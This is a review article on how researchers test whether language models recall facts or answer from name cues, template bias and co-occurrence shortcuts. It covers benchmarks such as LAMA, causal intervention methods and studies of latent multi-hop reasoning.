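# Fact recall and spurious co-occurrence in language models: the causal evidence

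## Correct answers, factual knowledge and spurious correlation

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict missing words or the words that come next. After training, it can complete many factual statements correctly without looking anything up. For example, given "Paris is the capital of", it will usually produce "France". Researchers call this ability fact recall. The term implies that the network stored the fact during training and retrieved it on request. But a correct answer can also come from a spurious association, a learned statistical link that predicts an answer but does not depend on the relation in the question. A common source of these links is co-occurrence, the appearance of two terms in the same sentence or document, whether or not the text states any relation between them.

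*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden, and its output would be the same in both cases.

Barack Obama is the opposite case. He was born in Honolulu but spent much of his career in Chicago, and text about him often mentions Chicago. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) ask whether a model that reads "Barack Obama was born in" ignores the word "born" and picks the place that most often appears alongside his name. Such a model would answer "Chicago", which is wrong. It would give the same answer for the same reason if asked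 where Obama worked before he entered national politics, and it would be right. The paper uses this example to illustrate its hypothesis and does not report any particular model's answer.

### How researchers score factual answers

Most of the research starts from fact triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden). Public databases such as Wikidata hold millions of them. To turn a triple into a test question, a researcher writes a sentence template for the relation ("[X] was born in [Y]"), inserts the subject and leaves the object out. The result is called a cloze prompt, a format that the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) traces to work by Taylor in 1953.

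*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) made cloze prompts the standard test of factual knowledge with a benchmark called LAMA. Much of the later work adopted the paper's definition that a model knows a fact if it fills in the right object. In LAMA, the model ranks about 21,000 single-word candidates for the blank. It scores one point if the right object comes first and nothing otherwise, a measure called precision at one.

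The best model Petroni and colleagues tested was BERT-large, a network of 340 million parameters that fills in masked words. It scored 32.3% on average across 41 Wikidata relations. A baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most frequent objects for each relation scored 22.0%. It took its frequencies from the test answers, and Petroni and colleagues meant it as an upper bound on what a model could achieve without using the subject. BERT-large did only slightly better than this baseline on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects, scoring 24.3% against just under 22%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", it scored 74.5% against 1.8%, so it must have used the subject in those cases. These scores don't show whether it used factual knowledge about the subject or only co-occurrence, because capitals and their countries also appear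 together often in text.

On a separate set of facts about births and deaths, BERT-large outscored a system built to extract relations from text. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that it might not have done so "for the right reasons", because it could have learned to associate objects with subjects from co-occurrence patterns. They also argued that using a single template per relation gives a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge, because another wording might have produced the correct answer. That argument holds for the number of facts a model can be prompted to produce, but not for the number it has stored as facts, because some correct completions may have another source.

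In one of their sample outputs, BERT-large gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability of being the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, with Naples, Milan and Bologna close behind. Florence is correct, but Rome came out marginally ahead, so the model scored zero. A tiny shift in those probabilities would have earned it a point without reflecting any more knowledge about Conti.

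Newer evaluations are stricter. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight free-form answers to each question from each of 13 models and had another model grade them. A question's score is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers. They count a model as knowing a fact only if it scores above one half on all four questions about it, two wordings that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject. A model rarely passes this test by luck alone. A name cue can help with both wordings that ask for the object, because a Swedish-sounding name suggests Sweden however the question is phrased, but it doesn't help in the reverse direction, from the country to the author.

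### Exact recall, heuristic recall and guesswork

Saynova and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can arrive at a factual answer. In exact recall, the model answers from a stored link between the specific subject, relation and object. In heuristic recall, it answers confidently without that link, relying on either a surface cue in the question, such as the form of a name, or a general association. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right type, such as a country, with no stable preference for that answer. For example, GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with "Russia", although Sonar Kollektiv is from Berlin. The model gave that answer for only one wording of the question.

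Any of the three can produce a true answer or a false one.

| How the answer arises | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Lindgren's birthplace: "Sweden", from a stored link between her, birth and Sweden | Lindgren's birthplace: "Norway", from a stored link learned from mistaken text |
| Heuristic recall | Lindgren's birthplace: "Sweden", from the sound of her name. Obama's workplace: "Chicago", from co-occurrence | Obama's birthplace: "Chicago", from co-occurrence |
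| Guesswork | Lindgren's birthplace: "Sweden", one of several countries the model might have named | Obama's birthplace: "Boston", one of several cities the model might have named |

The Norway entry counts as recall even though the answer is wrong, because a model can learn a link from text that is mistaken or out of date. This may look odd, since everyday speech reserves "recall" for truths. Saynova and colleagues do the same in their PRISM datasets, where every example of exact recall is correct by construction. An accuracy score counts the entries in the "correct" column without recording how each answer arose.

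Philosophers have long held that a true belief can fail to be knowledge because of how the believer formed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the case of William, who flips a coin and believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. If it does, William was right but did not know. The same article describes a "lightweight" sense of "know" that some philosophers accept. For example, a teacher who asks how many students know the capital of Austria may only want to count those who answer "Vienna". LAMA-style scoring measures knowledge in roughly this sense.

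In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. Several of them exclude the lucky guess. Under one, a guess is not a belief, because a belief must cohere with the believer's other beliefs. Under another, a guess lacks justification. A third, the "virtue" definition, requires the believer to reach the truth by aiming at it, not by accident. Fierro and colleagues tested the coherence requirement on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the fact, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know this fact under the coherence definition, although a cloze test would have credited it with the fact.

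They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 62% agreed with the virtue definition, as did 57% of the computer scientists. The groups differed on bare true belief, with 49% of the philosophers disagreeing with it and 52% of the computer scientists agreeing. The survey wording left out that definition's coherence requirement, which may have reduced support for it. Accuracy scores cannot test the virtue definition, which both groups favoured, because it depends on what caused the belief.

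It is harder to decide whether heuristic recall counts as knowledge than whether a correct guess from a coin flip does. A Swedish-sounding name is real evidence of a Swedish birthplace, and on some accounts of justification, a method that usually yields truths justifies the beliefs it produces. The sensitivity condition, which the philosopher Robert Nozick defended in 1981, distinguishes the cases more clearly. A belief is sensitive if the believer would not have held it had it been false. If Lindgren had been born in Denmark under the same name, and the reference books recorded it, a model that answers from a stored link would answer Denmark, while a model that answers from the name would still answer Sweden, so only the first would meet the condition. Like a causal question, Nozick's condition concerns what would happen if something were different.

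### When an association is a reasonable basis for an answer

Elazar and colleagues treat a model's reliance on an association as a defect only when the training text stated the fact. In that case the model has failed to learn the fact, and its answer will be wrong whenever the fact doesn't fit the association. If the training text never gave the birthplace of the physicist Enrico Fermi, a good model should still make an educated guess, and the Italian form of his name makes Rome a sensible one. Ignoring that cue would make the model worse at questions it can't answer any other way.

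Elazar and colleagues argue that relying on the association was a fault in their own tests, because their facts come from a database aligned with Wikipedia and the models they tested had trained on Wikipedia. This shows that the text was available to the models but not that they retained it, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why effects differ between relations. If a model trained on a fact but did not retain it, the association may be the best basis it has left for an answer. In that case the model failed to learn the fact, but its answer is as reasonable as the guess about Fermi.

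An educated guess and a recalled fact look the same to the reader. The errors from guessing are also concentrated in atypical cases. A model that infers birthplaces from names will do well on people born where their names suggest and badly on emigrants' children, and its average accuracy will hide this if the test set contains mostly typical cases.

### Causes, confounders and interventions

To find out how a language model arrived at an answer, researchers use terms from causal inference, which developed largely in medicine and the social sciences. In the basic definition given in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024), one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct influence. Researchers draw the graph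 from what they believe about the subject, not from the data, and their conclusions depend on it.

The graph matters most where there is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so can create a correlation between them. Suppose a model tends to name a place as someone's birthplace when the person and the place often co-occur in the training text. Co-occurrence may cause these answers, but the truth of the fact could produce the same pattern by itself. Writers have a reason to mention a person together with their true birthplace, and they also write sentences that state the birthplace outright.

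In a hypothetical set of 100 true and 100 false pairs of person and birthplace, 80 of the true pairs and 20 of the false ones co-occur often. The model names the place for 70% of true pairs and 10% of false ones, regardless of how often they co-occur. It therefore names the place for 58% of the pairs that co-occur often and 22% of those that do not. This 36-point gap comes entirely from the confounder, whether the pair is true, and disappears when the researcher analyses true and false pairs separately.

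Comparing like with like in this way is called adjustment. If X is the supposed cause, Y the outcome and Z the confounder, the formula is

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Adjustment finds how often the outcome occurs at each value of the confounder, then averages those rates according to how common each value is. The term do(X = x) means setting X to a chosen value by intervention, whereas the ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) describes cases where X was observed to have that value. The invented example was designed so that the two differ. *Causality, mediation and time* describes an intervention as surgery on the causal graph. The intervention removes the arrow that points into X, so the confounder no longer affects X, and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Adjustment is meant to reach the same result by calculation, and it succeeds only if the researcher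 has measured every confounder that matters.

The usual summary of a causal effect is the average treatment effect, or ATE, the mean difference in an outcome between having the supposed cause present and having it absent:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

Here E stands for the mean. For Obama, X could be whether Chicago is the place that co-occurs with his name most often in the training text, and Y whether the model answers "Chicago". Over many such cases, an ATE of zero would mean the co-occurrence ranking makes no difference to the answer on average. An ATE of 0.2 would mean that ranking first raises the probability of the associated answer by an average of 20 percentage points.

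Bulbulia explains that the measure has to be an average because a patient either takes the drug or does not. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so researchers compare randomly assigned groups. This limit only partly applies to language models. A researcher can run the same trained network twice on the same question, changing one word or one internal value between runs, and see both outcomes. Changing the training text is much harder, because each alternative text requires training a new model. Elazar and colleagues judged that impractical for large models, so they drew a causal graph and estimated the effects of co-occurrence from existing data.

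The phrase "causal pathway" can therefore refer to two things. One is the pathway through training, in which facts in the world lead people to write sentences, the sentences shape the network's parameters, and the parameters determine its predictions. The other is the pathway from the prompt through the network's layers to the output when the model answers a single question. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that the network is itself a complete causal graph in this second sense, and that researchers can read and change every value in it.

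Evidence about one pathway does not settle questions about the other. An experiment on the network's internal states might establish that the answer "Sweden" depends on how the network represents the name Lindgren. It would not show whether that representation formed from sentences about her birth, from the many other sentences that mention her and Sweden together, or from Swedish names in general. Retraining on altered text could show that co-occurrence makes the answer "Chicago" more likely, but not which layers carry the effect.

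### When two routes lead to the same answer

A true fact causes people to write its subject and object together. Lindgren came from Sweden, and reference books record this. Because she came from Sweden, she also wrote in Swedish and set her stories there, so she appears in many sentences that mention Sweden but not her birth. Co-occurrence is therefore good evidence for the fact, but a model could also use it as a shortcut, or rely on her Swedish-sounding name, to answer correctly without having learned any statement of the fact.

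An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. In a standard example from philosophy, which Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so anyone who tests the throws by removing one at a time will find that neither made a difference. In a variant that philosophers call preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Removing her throw still leaves a broken bottle, because Billy's rock then hits it.

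The same problem arises if a researcher deletes every sentence that states Lindgren's birthplace, retrains the model and again gets "Sweden". Those sentences may still have contributed to the original answer, because her name and the remaining co-occurrences could be enough to produce it without them. Deleting the co-occurrences and keeping the explicit statements could lead to the opposite mistake of concluding that the co-occurrences played no part.

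It is unclear how often this problem occurs in practice. Mueller noted in July 2024 that researchers had found preemption among components inside language models, where some components take over when others are disabled, but that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large model. Effects in networks usually add up, so removing one contributor tends to weaken the result measurably even when it doesn't eliminate it. It is therefore useful to record the probability a model gives to "Sweden" as well as whether "Sweden" ranks first.

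Cases in which the two routes lead to different answers are more informative. For Obama's birthplace, the stored fact leads to Honolulu and the association to Chicago, so the answer shows which had the stronger influence, though it shows less about what the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 could reproduce 95–98% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts when given the passage that originally led up to them, yet failed on 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer ordinary questions without intermediate reasoning. A model that answers "Chicago" may therefore still have Honolulu stored but fail to recall it when asked. These figures need some caution, because a passage of about a hundred words supplies associations of its own. Calderon and colleagues screened out facts that looked guessable from the passage, but they used another language model to do so.

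When both routes lead to the same answer, researchers have to intervene on one while holding the other fixed or blocking it. An invented person with a Swedish-sounding name has no birthplace in the training text and has never co-occurred with Sweden there, so if a model confidently assigns that person to Sweden, the name must be responsible. This shows that such a name is enough to produce the answer. Researchers need a further test to tell whether the name also produced the answer about Lindgren, for whom the model had other material to draw on.

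## Cues in the question that can produce a correct answer

Within months of LAMA's release in 2019, researchers asked how many of the correct answers came from the wording of the questions. A question can contain its own answer, include a person's name that makes their nationality easy to guess, or use a sentence template that favours one popular answer whatever the subject. In a question that combines two facts, the first and last terms may appear together so often in text that a model can answer without using the fact that connects them. Most of the early tests used BERT and similar fill-in-the-blank models, which are very small by current standards.

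### Names that give the answer away

Someone who knows nothing about cars could complete "Fiat Multipla is produced by", because the answer is the first word of the question. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) searched LAMA for questions whose correct answer is part of the subject's name. These made up 12% of the factual questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those about what something was named after.

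Personal names can give an answer away less directly. Poerner and colleagues report that BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors. These errors suggest that the model's correct answer about Marais may also have come from his name rather than from knowledge about him.

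To measure how much such names helped, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions that the names made easy. They first deleted every question whose answer appeared in the subject's name. For questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death, they then asked BERT about each part of the name separately, using prompts such as "Nilsson is a common name in the following language". If the correct answer was among BERT's top three for either part, they deleted the original question. For example, they deleted the question about the singer Tommy Nilsson's native language because BERT ranked Swedish first for "Nilsson", even though Swedish was not in its top three for "Tommy". This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages and 56% of those about nationality. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

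Poerner and colleagues also tested E-BERT-replace, a version of BERT-base in which they replaced the subject's name with a vector, a list of numbers that stood for that particular person or thing. The input therefore did not include the name's spelling.

| Questions included | BERT-base | BERT-large | E-BERT-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All factual questions | 29.2% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| Without answers inside the subject's name | 22.3% | 24.6% | 29.2% |
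| Also without revealing personal names (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 28.2% |

BERT-base lost nine percentage points after the filtering, while E-BERT-replace lost less than one on the same questions. The difference therefore comes mostly from the spelling of the names, not from the remaining questions being harder. BERT may still have learned some of the facts behind the questions that the filters removed. For example, it may have learned that Nilsson's native language was Swedish and also associated his surname with Swedish, and either would have been enough to produce the correct answer.

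E-BERT-replace hides the spelling of a name, which removes one surface cue but leaves co-occurrence in place. Its entity vectors came from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns to represent each entity partly by predicting words from it and partly from the links between Wikipedia pages. The vector for Marais could easily reflect how often "French" appears near his name. The comparison with BERT therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Poerner and colleagues draw, which is that E-BERT-replace relies more on factual knowledge than BERT does.

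Models given extra knowledge from databases or similar sources still depended on helpful names. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists scores for six such models. On the Wikidata questions, all six scored between six and nine points lower on LAMA-UHN than on LAMA.

*BERT-kNN* (2020) combined BERT with a search of Wikipedia, and the combination beat BERT alone by about ten points on LAMA and by more on LAMA-UHN. BERT had trained on Wikipedia and still could not recall what the search found there, so the paper concludes that BERT's knowledge consists mainly of guesses. The result shows that BERT failed to retain many facts, but it is weaker evidence that BERT guessed the answers it got right, since it may have retained some of those facts.

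### The template's favourite answer

A model can also produce a correct answer without using the subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid both the subject and the object from BERT-large, leaving only a template such as "was born in" with a blank on either side. They compared the distribution of answers the model favoured for these templates with the distribution of answers it gave when the subjects were included. The correlation between the two was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations.

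Favouring certain answers for each relation helps a model on LAMA because the correct answers are unevenly distributed. On average, the five most common answers for a relation cover 48% of its questions. Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but makes every answer within a relation equally common, so the top five cover only 8%. The distribution of BERT-large's predictions hardly changed between the tests. Its five most frequent predictions covered 58% of the questions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, while its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

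The same bias affects attempts to find better prompts. Other researchers had raised BERT's LAMA score by collecting templates from text or searching for them automatically. In Cao and colleagues' tests, hand-written templates scored 30.4%, collected ones 39.5% and automatically found ones 40.4%. With the better-scoring templates, the answers BERT favoured were also closer to LAMA's answer distribution. Some of these templates had little to do with the relation being tested. On questions about where people worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0% and "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%. For citizenship, "[X] returned to [Y]" scored 43.6%, while the more natural "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored zero.

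A different wording of the prompt may score higher only because the answers it tends to elicit are common in the test. This weakens the argument from Petroni and colleagues that a single template gives a lower bound on what a model knows.

Cao and colleagues describe BERT's behaviour as guided guessing, in which the template determines most of the answer and the subject has a moderate influence. Their figures show that the subject matters a good deal. Always giving the most common answer on WIKI-UNI would score about 1.7%, and BERT-large scored almost ten times as much. The correlations compare totals, so they cannot show how the model answered any particular question. A model could answer "London" equally often with and without the subject, and still give that answer for the right people when their names are included. Accuracy probably also fell because a balanced test contains more rare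 answers, and BERT's training text will have contained less about those.

Two further experiments in the same paper added information to the prompt. Placing a solved example before the question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", helped BERT-large give an answer of the right type. It did not help the model choose between answers of that type, and the correct one moved up or down the ranking more or less at random. Adding a relevant passage helped mainly when the passage contained the answer. When Cao and colleagues blanked out the answer, accuracy still improved as long as the model could work out the missing word from the rest of the passage.

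Elazar and colleagues mention a related hypothesis from Dufter and others (2021) that a model picks, from words of the right type, the one most similar to the subject, much like a nearest-neighbour search. This would fit both sets of results. The template would determine the type and favour some answers, and the subject would favour words that resemble it or often appear with it.

### Removing words and measuring the effect

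Hiding the subject is an intervention on the question. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this method to other words and to about 4.8 million test samples. They took Wikipedia sentences that state a Wikidata fact, blanked out the object and asked BERT-type models to restore it. They then hid some of the remaining words, about four out of 23 on average, and measured how much worse the models did.

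They chose which words to hide in four ways:

- **Knowledge-dependent words** name the subject and the relation, which together determine the answer in the database.
- **Nearby words** are those closest to the blank.
- **Highly co-occurring words** are much more frequent in Wikipedia sentences that contain the answer than in Wikipedia as a whole.
- **Random words** serve as a control.

One example is a sentence about Christopher Columbus that leaves out the date of his death. The knowledge-dependent words are "Columbus" and "died", the nearby words are "died" and "was", and the highly co-occurring words are "Columbus" and "explorer".

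The effect of a group of words is an average treatment effect, with the words in the prompt as the treatment:

ATE = E[s | do(W = original words)] − E[s | do(W = blanks)]

W is the set of chosen words, and s is one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so s is 1 if the correct answer ranks first and 0.5 if it ranks second. If the correct answer is outside the top 100, s is zero. This ATE measures the effect along the path from prompt to output, not the path through training.

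Li and colleagues then tested the models on the same facts with separate template questions, in several wordings. For the facts a model had restored correctly in the Wikipedia sentence, they calculated whether greater dependence on a group of words correlated with more accurate and consistent answers to the new questions. The results for BERT-large follow.

| Words hidden | Accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences | ATE | Correlation with success on new questions |
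|---|---|---|---|
| None besides the answer | 36.9% | – | – |
| Knowledge-dependent | 22.1% | 0.160 | 0.14 |
| Nearby | 2.7% | 0.411 | −0.16 |
| Highly co-occurring | 19.0% | 0.179 | 0.00 |
| Random | 27.1% | 0.100 | −0.08 |

In all 17 models, hiding nearby words reduced accuracy the most, followed by highly co-occurring words and then knowledge-dependent ones. Yet dependence on knowledge-dependent words had the strongest positive correlation with success on the new questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the models capture facts ineffectively because they depend most on nearby words, which help least.

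Nearby words often show what kind of answer belongs in the blank. Without "died" and "was", a reader could not tell whether the Columbus sentence was missing a date, a place or a title. Even a person who knew when Columbus died would do badly, so the drop to 2.7% without nearby words is not evidence that the model doesn't know the facts.

Dependence on nearby words does seem to be associated with memorised text, though. The more a model relied on them, the better it restored the Wikipedia sentences, which were probably in its training data, and the worse it did on the new questions. For example, SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, used the words around the blank to restore a place name in a sentence about the English hamlet of Drayton, but failed when asked directly where Drayton is.

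The comparison between knowledge and co-occurrence is weaker still. The two groups of words overlap by 44%, because a subject's name is often among the words that appear most with the answer. Li and colleagues argue that the overlap does no harm, since each ATE is an average over a different set of samples. But "Columbus" contributes to both averages, and the gap between 0.160 and 0.179 is too small to show that BERT-large relies more on co-occurrence than on facts. The correlations are also low. The highest for knowledge-dependent words in any model was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Because the correlations compare different facts, a third factor, such as how often the training text mentioned a fact, could explain them.

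### What a change to the input can show

If hiding "Astrid Lindgren" changes a model's answer from "Sweden" to something else, the answer depended on her name. The experiment does not show whether the model used a stored fact about her, the Swedish sound of her name, or the name's co-occurrence with "Sweden" in the training data, because all three depend on seeing the name.

This is also a problem for the label "knowledge-dependent", which identifies the words that determine the answer in a database, not what the network does with them. A model that guesses birthplaces from surnames depends on the subject's name as much as one that has learned the birthplaces. The positive correlation Li and colleagues found is therefore compatible with heuristic recall, at least for facts a model can guess from a name.

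Blanking out words also lowers accuracy because a sentence full of gaps is unlike ordinary text. In one version of ALBERT, another model based on BERT, hiding random words reduced accuracy by 25.8 points, and hiding the subject and relation reduced it by 24.7. Much of the apparent effect of hiding the subject and relation in that model must therefore come from the disruption itself.

Replacing words is more informative than removing them if the replacement changes one thing and keeps another. E-BERT-replace removed the spelling of the subject's name but kept the subject's identity. Substituting an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name keeps only the form of the name. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) applies this idea to training, using invented people whose surnames predict their attributes. The researchers control how strong that correlation is.

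Changes to the input are easiest to interpret when researchers have planted the cue themselves, a control they don't have with ordinary text. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) did this with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several passages. The experiment used COCONUT, a method that trains a model to do its intermediate reasoning in internal vectors instead of words. One model was trained on passages with an added shortcut that pointed to the correct answer. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the shortcut was present, 13% when it was absent and almost zero when it pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without shortcuts stayed slightly above 60% whether the shortcut favoured the right answer or a wrong one. The changes in accuracy show that the first model relied on the shortcut.

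### Shortcuts in two-step questions

Some questions require two facts. To say which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a person would first recall that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. Researchers call the intermediate item, here the year, the bridge entity. When a model goes through both steps without writing them out, they call the process latent two-hop reasoning. A model could instead answer "the United States" because that country often appears alongside Johansson's name, or because it is a common answer to questions about host countries.

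Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, measured how often direct links of this kind occur in text. They took 3,000 chains of two, three or four facts and found that the first and last entities appeared together in Wikipedia at least once for more than two thirds of the chains. The counts varied widely. "Twitter" and "United States of America" co-occurred 35,435 times, for a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, while "Jerry Rivers" and "Donald Trump" never co-occurred, for a question asking who heads the country of which Jerry Rivers is a citizen.

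These counts show where a shortcut could form. To test whether models used one, Ju and colleagues edited the parameters of two small open models, GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, to change single facts. Suppose a model has learned that the next Olympics will be in Japan, and an edit changes the country to France. When asked which continent will host the Games, a model that reasons through the country should now answer Europe, while one with a direct link from the Games to Asia will still answer Asia.

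In 15% to 24% of the edited chains, depending on the model (of two) and the editing method (of three), the model answered every single-fact question correctly after the edit but gave the old final answer to at least one of three wordings of the full question. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of the failures to shortcuts. Chains for which the model gave the old answer to all three wordings tended to have first and last entities that co-occurred more often.

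An old answer may also survive because an edit changed the model's reply to a direct question without changing every part of the network that stores the fact. The model could then still reason from the Games to Japan to Asia, without a shortcut. The link with co-occurrence favours Ju and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it, because a network may also store facts about frequently mentioned entities in more places.

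They also tried to remove the shortcuts. For chains whose first and last entities co-occurred more than ten times, they identified the internal units that contributed most to the original answer and set them to zero. With one editing method, the rate of shortcut failures fell from 31.1% to 21.5% in LLaMA-2, but only from 25.8% to 25.4% in GPT-J. Even the larger drop is ambiguous, because disabling units that support the old answer should make that answer less likely whether or not the model used a shortcut.

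Ju and colleagues also compare the units that matter for a full question with those for its component facts. In GPT-J, the overlap was 2.9% for chains with frequent co-occurrence and 3.4% for the others. When the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning, the figures rose to 3.5% and 3.6%. The differences are in the direction expected if the model uses shortcuts, but they are small. Ju and colleagues note that grammar and vocabulary also affect which units become active.

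#### Testing without the shortcut

Instead of looking for shortcuts, researchers can remove the questions that allow them. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues did not do this in their earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether mentioning him indirectly made the model recall him internally, and whether stronger recall led it to make better use of what it knew about his mother. For some types of relation, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80% of prompts. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and only that step became stronger in larger models.

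Much the same team published a stricter test in 2025. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The team selected relations and facts for which such co-occurrence was unlikely, and removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or from a partial match between names. They could not be certain which entities had appeared together, because developers keep most training text private and outsiders have to approximate it.

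They report latent composability, the share of two-step questions a model answers correctly among those for which it knows both component facts. This measure doesn't count a missing fact as a failure to combine facts. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Direct co-occurrence therefore cannot explain all correct two-step answers, and the low score for years suggests that a correct answer to the Johansson question deserves particular suspicion.

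The high score for countries does not prove that the first step was exact recall, because names of people and institutions often hint at a country, though almost never at a year. A model could infer the country from a name and still use a stored fact for the second step. The filters against guessing target the final answer, so they may miss this.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem of unknown training text by teaching models invented facts. No document could have linked the first entity to the answer, so a correct answer had to come from combining the facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The failure may reflect how models learn facts in a short round of extra training more than how they use facts from their original training. The success with mixed facts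 is more useful because it shows models combining facts when no shortcut is available.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises work showing that the later layers of a network often do not use a bridge entity that earlier layers have retrieved. A wrong two-step answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks either fact.

### Which cues survive in current models

The evidence about names and templates comes mainly from older models. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) studied templates' bias toward certain answers mainly in BERT and RoBERTa, and added Llama 2 7B only to test whether a correction for the bias would work there too. The uneven answer distributions that Cao and colleagues found in LAMA can still inflate scores in any test built the same way, and a question that contains its own answer is easy for any model. It is unclear how much the strongest models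 of 2026 depend on these cues when they can also recall the fact.

*NameBERT* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a somewhat newer model, GPT-4o. It used 1,041 questions with people's names as answers, taken from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. GPT-4o answered 33.6% correctly. Its wrong answers had largely the same mix of nationalities as the correct answers. If it had defaulted to English names whenever it could not recall, say, a Japanese one, its wrong answers would have included too many English names. One explanation is that the model used details in the question to infer what sort of name to expect, then guessed within the right group. However, the comparison covers only the overall mix and does not show that each wrong name had the same nationality as the right one.

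The evidence is better for two-step questions, and the change has been large. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that combine unrelated facts, such as asking which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla and that element are unlikely to be mentioned together in text. Each template had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which appear beside one name so often that they are effectively another name for that person.

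GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34% on three-step questions, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro got these scores with filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question that gave them more room to compute. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mode, so he used a workaround and counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some hidden reasoning went unreported.

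In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, Subramani (2026) informally tested two later OpenAI models on 24 new prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every prompt and much better on many. Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

One group of prompts is especially useful for judging cues because they all have the same correct answer. Each asks the model to count the letters in the surname of the inventor an airport is named after, then give the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how many steps it takes to identify the city the airport serves. Astra was right 100% of the time when the prompt named Belgrade, 70% when it described the city as the national capital farthest down the Danube, and 62% when it also identified the river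 by its connection to Ulm instead of by name. Astra's accuracy fell to 20% when the prompt described Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace. This decline suggests that Astra had to work through the added steps, because a favourite answer attached to the shared part of the template would have produced similar scores throughout. Subramani accepts, however, that Astra may have skipped some of the steps on some questions.

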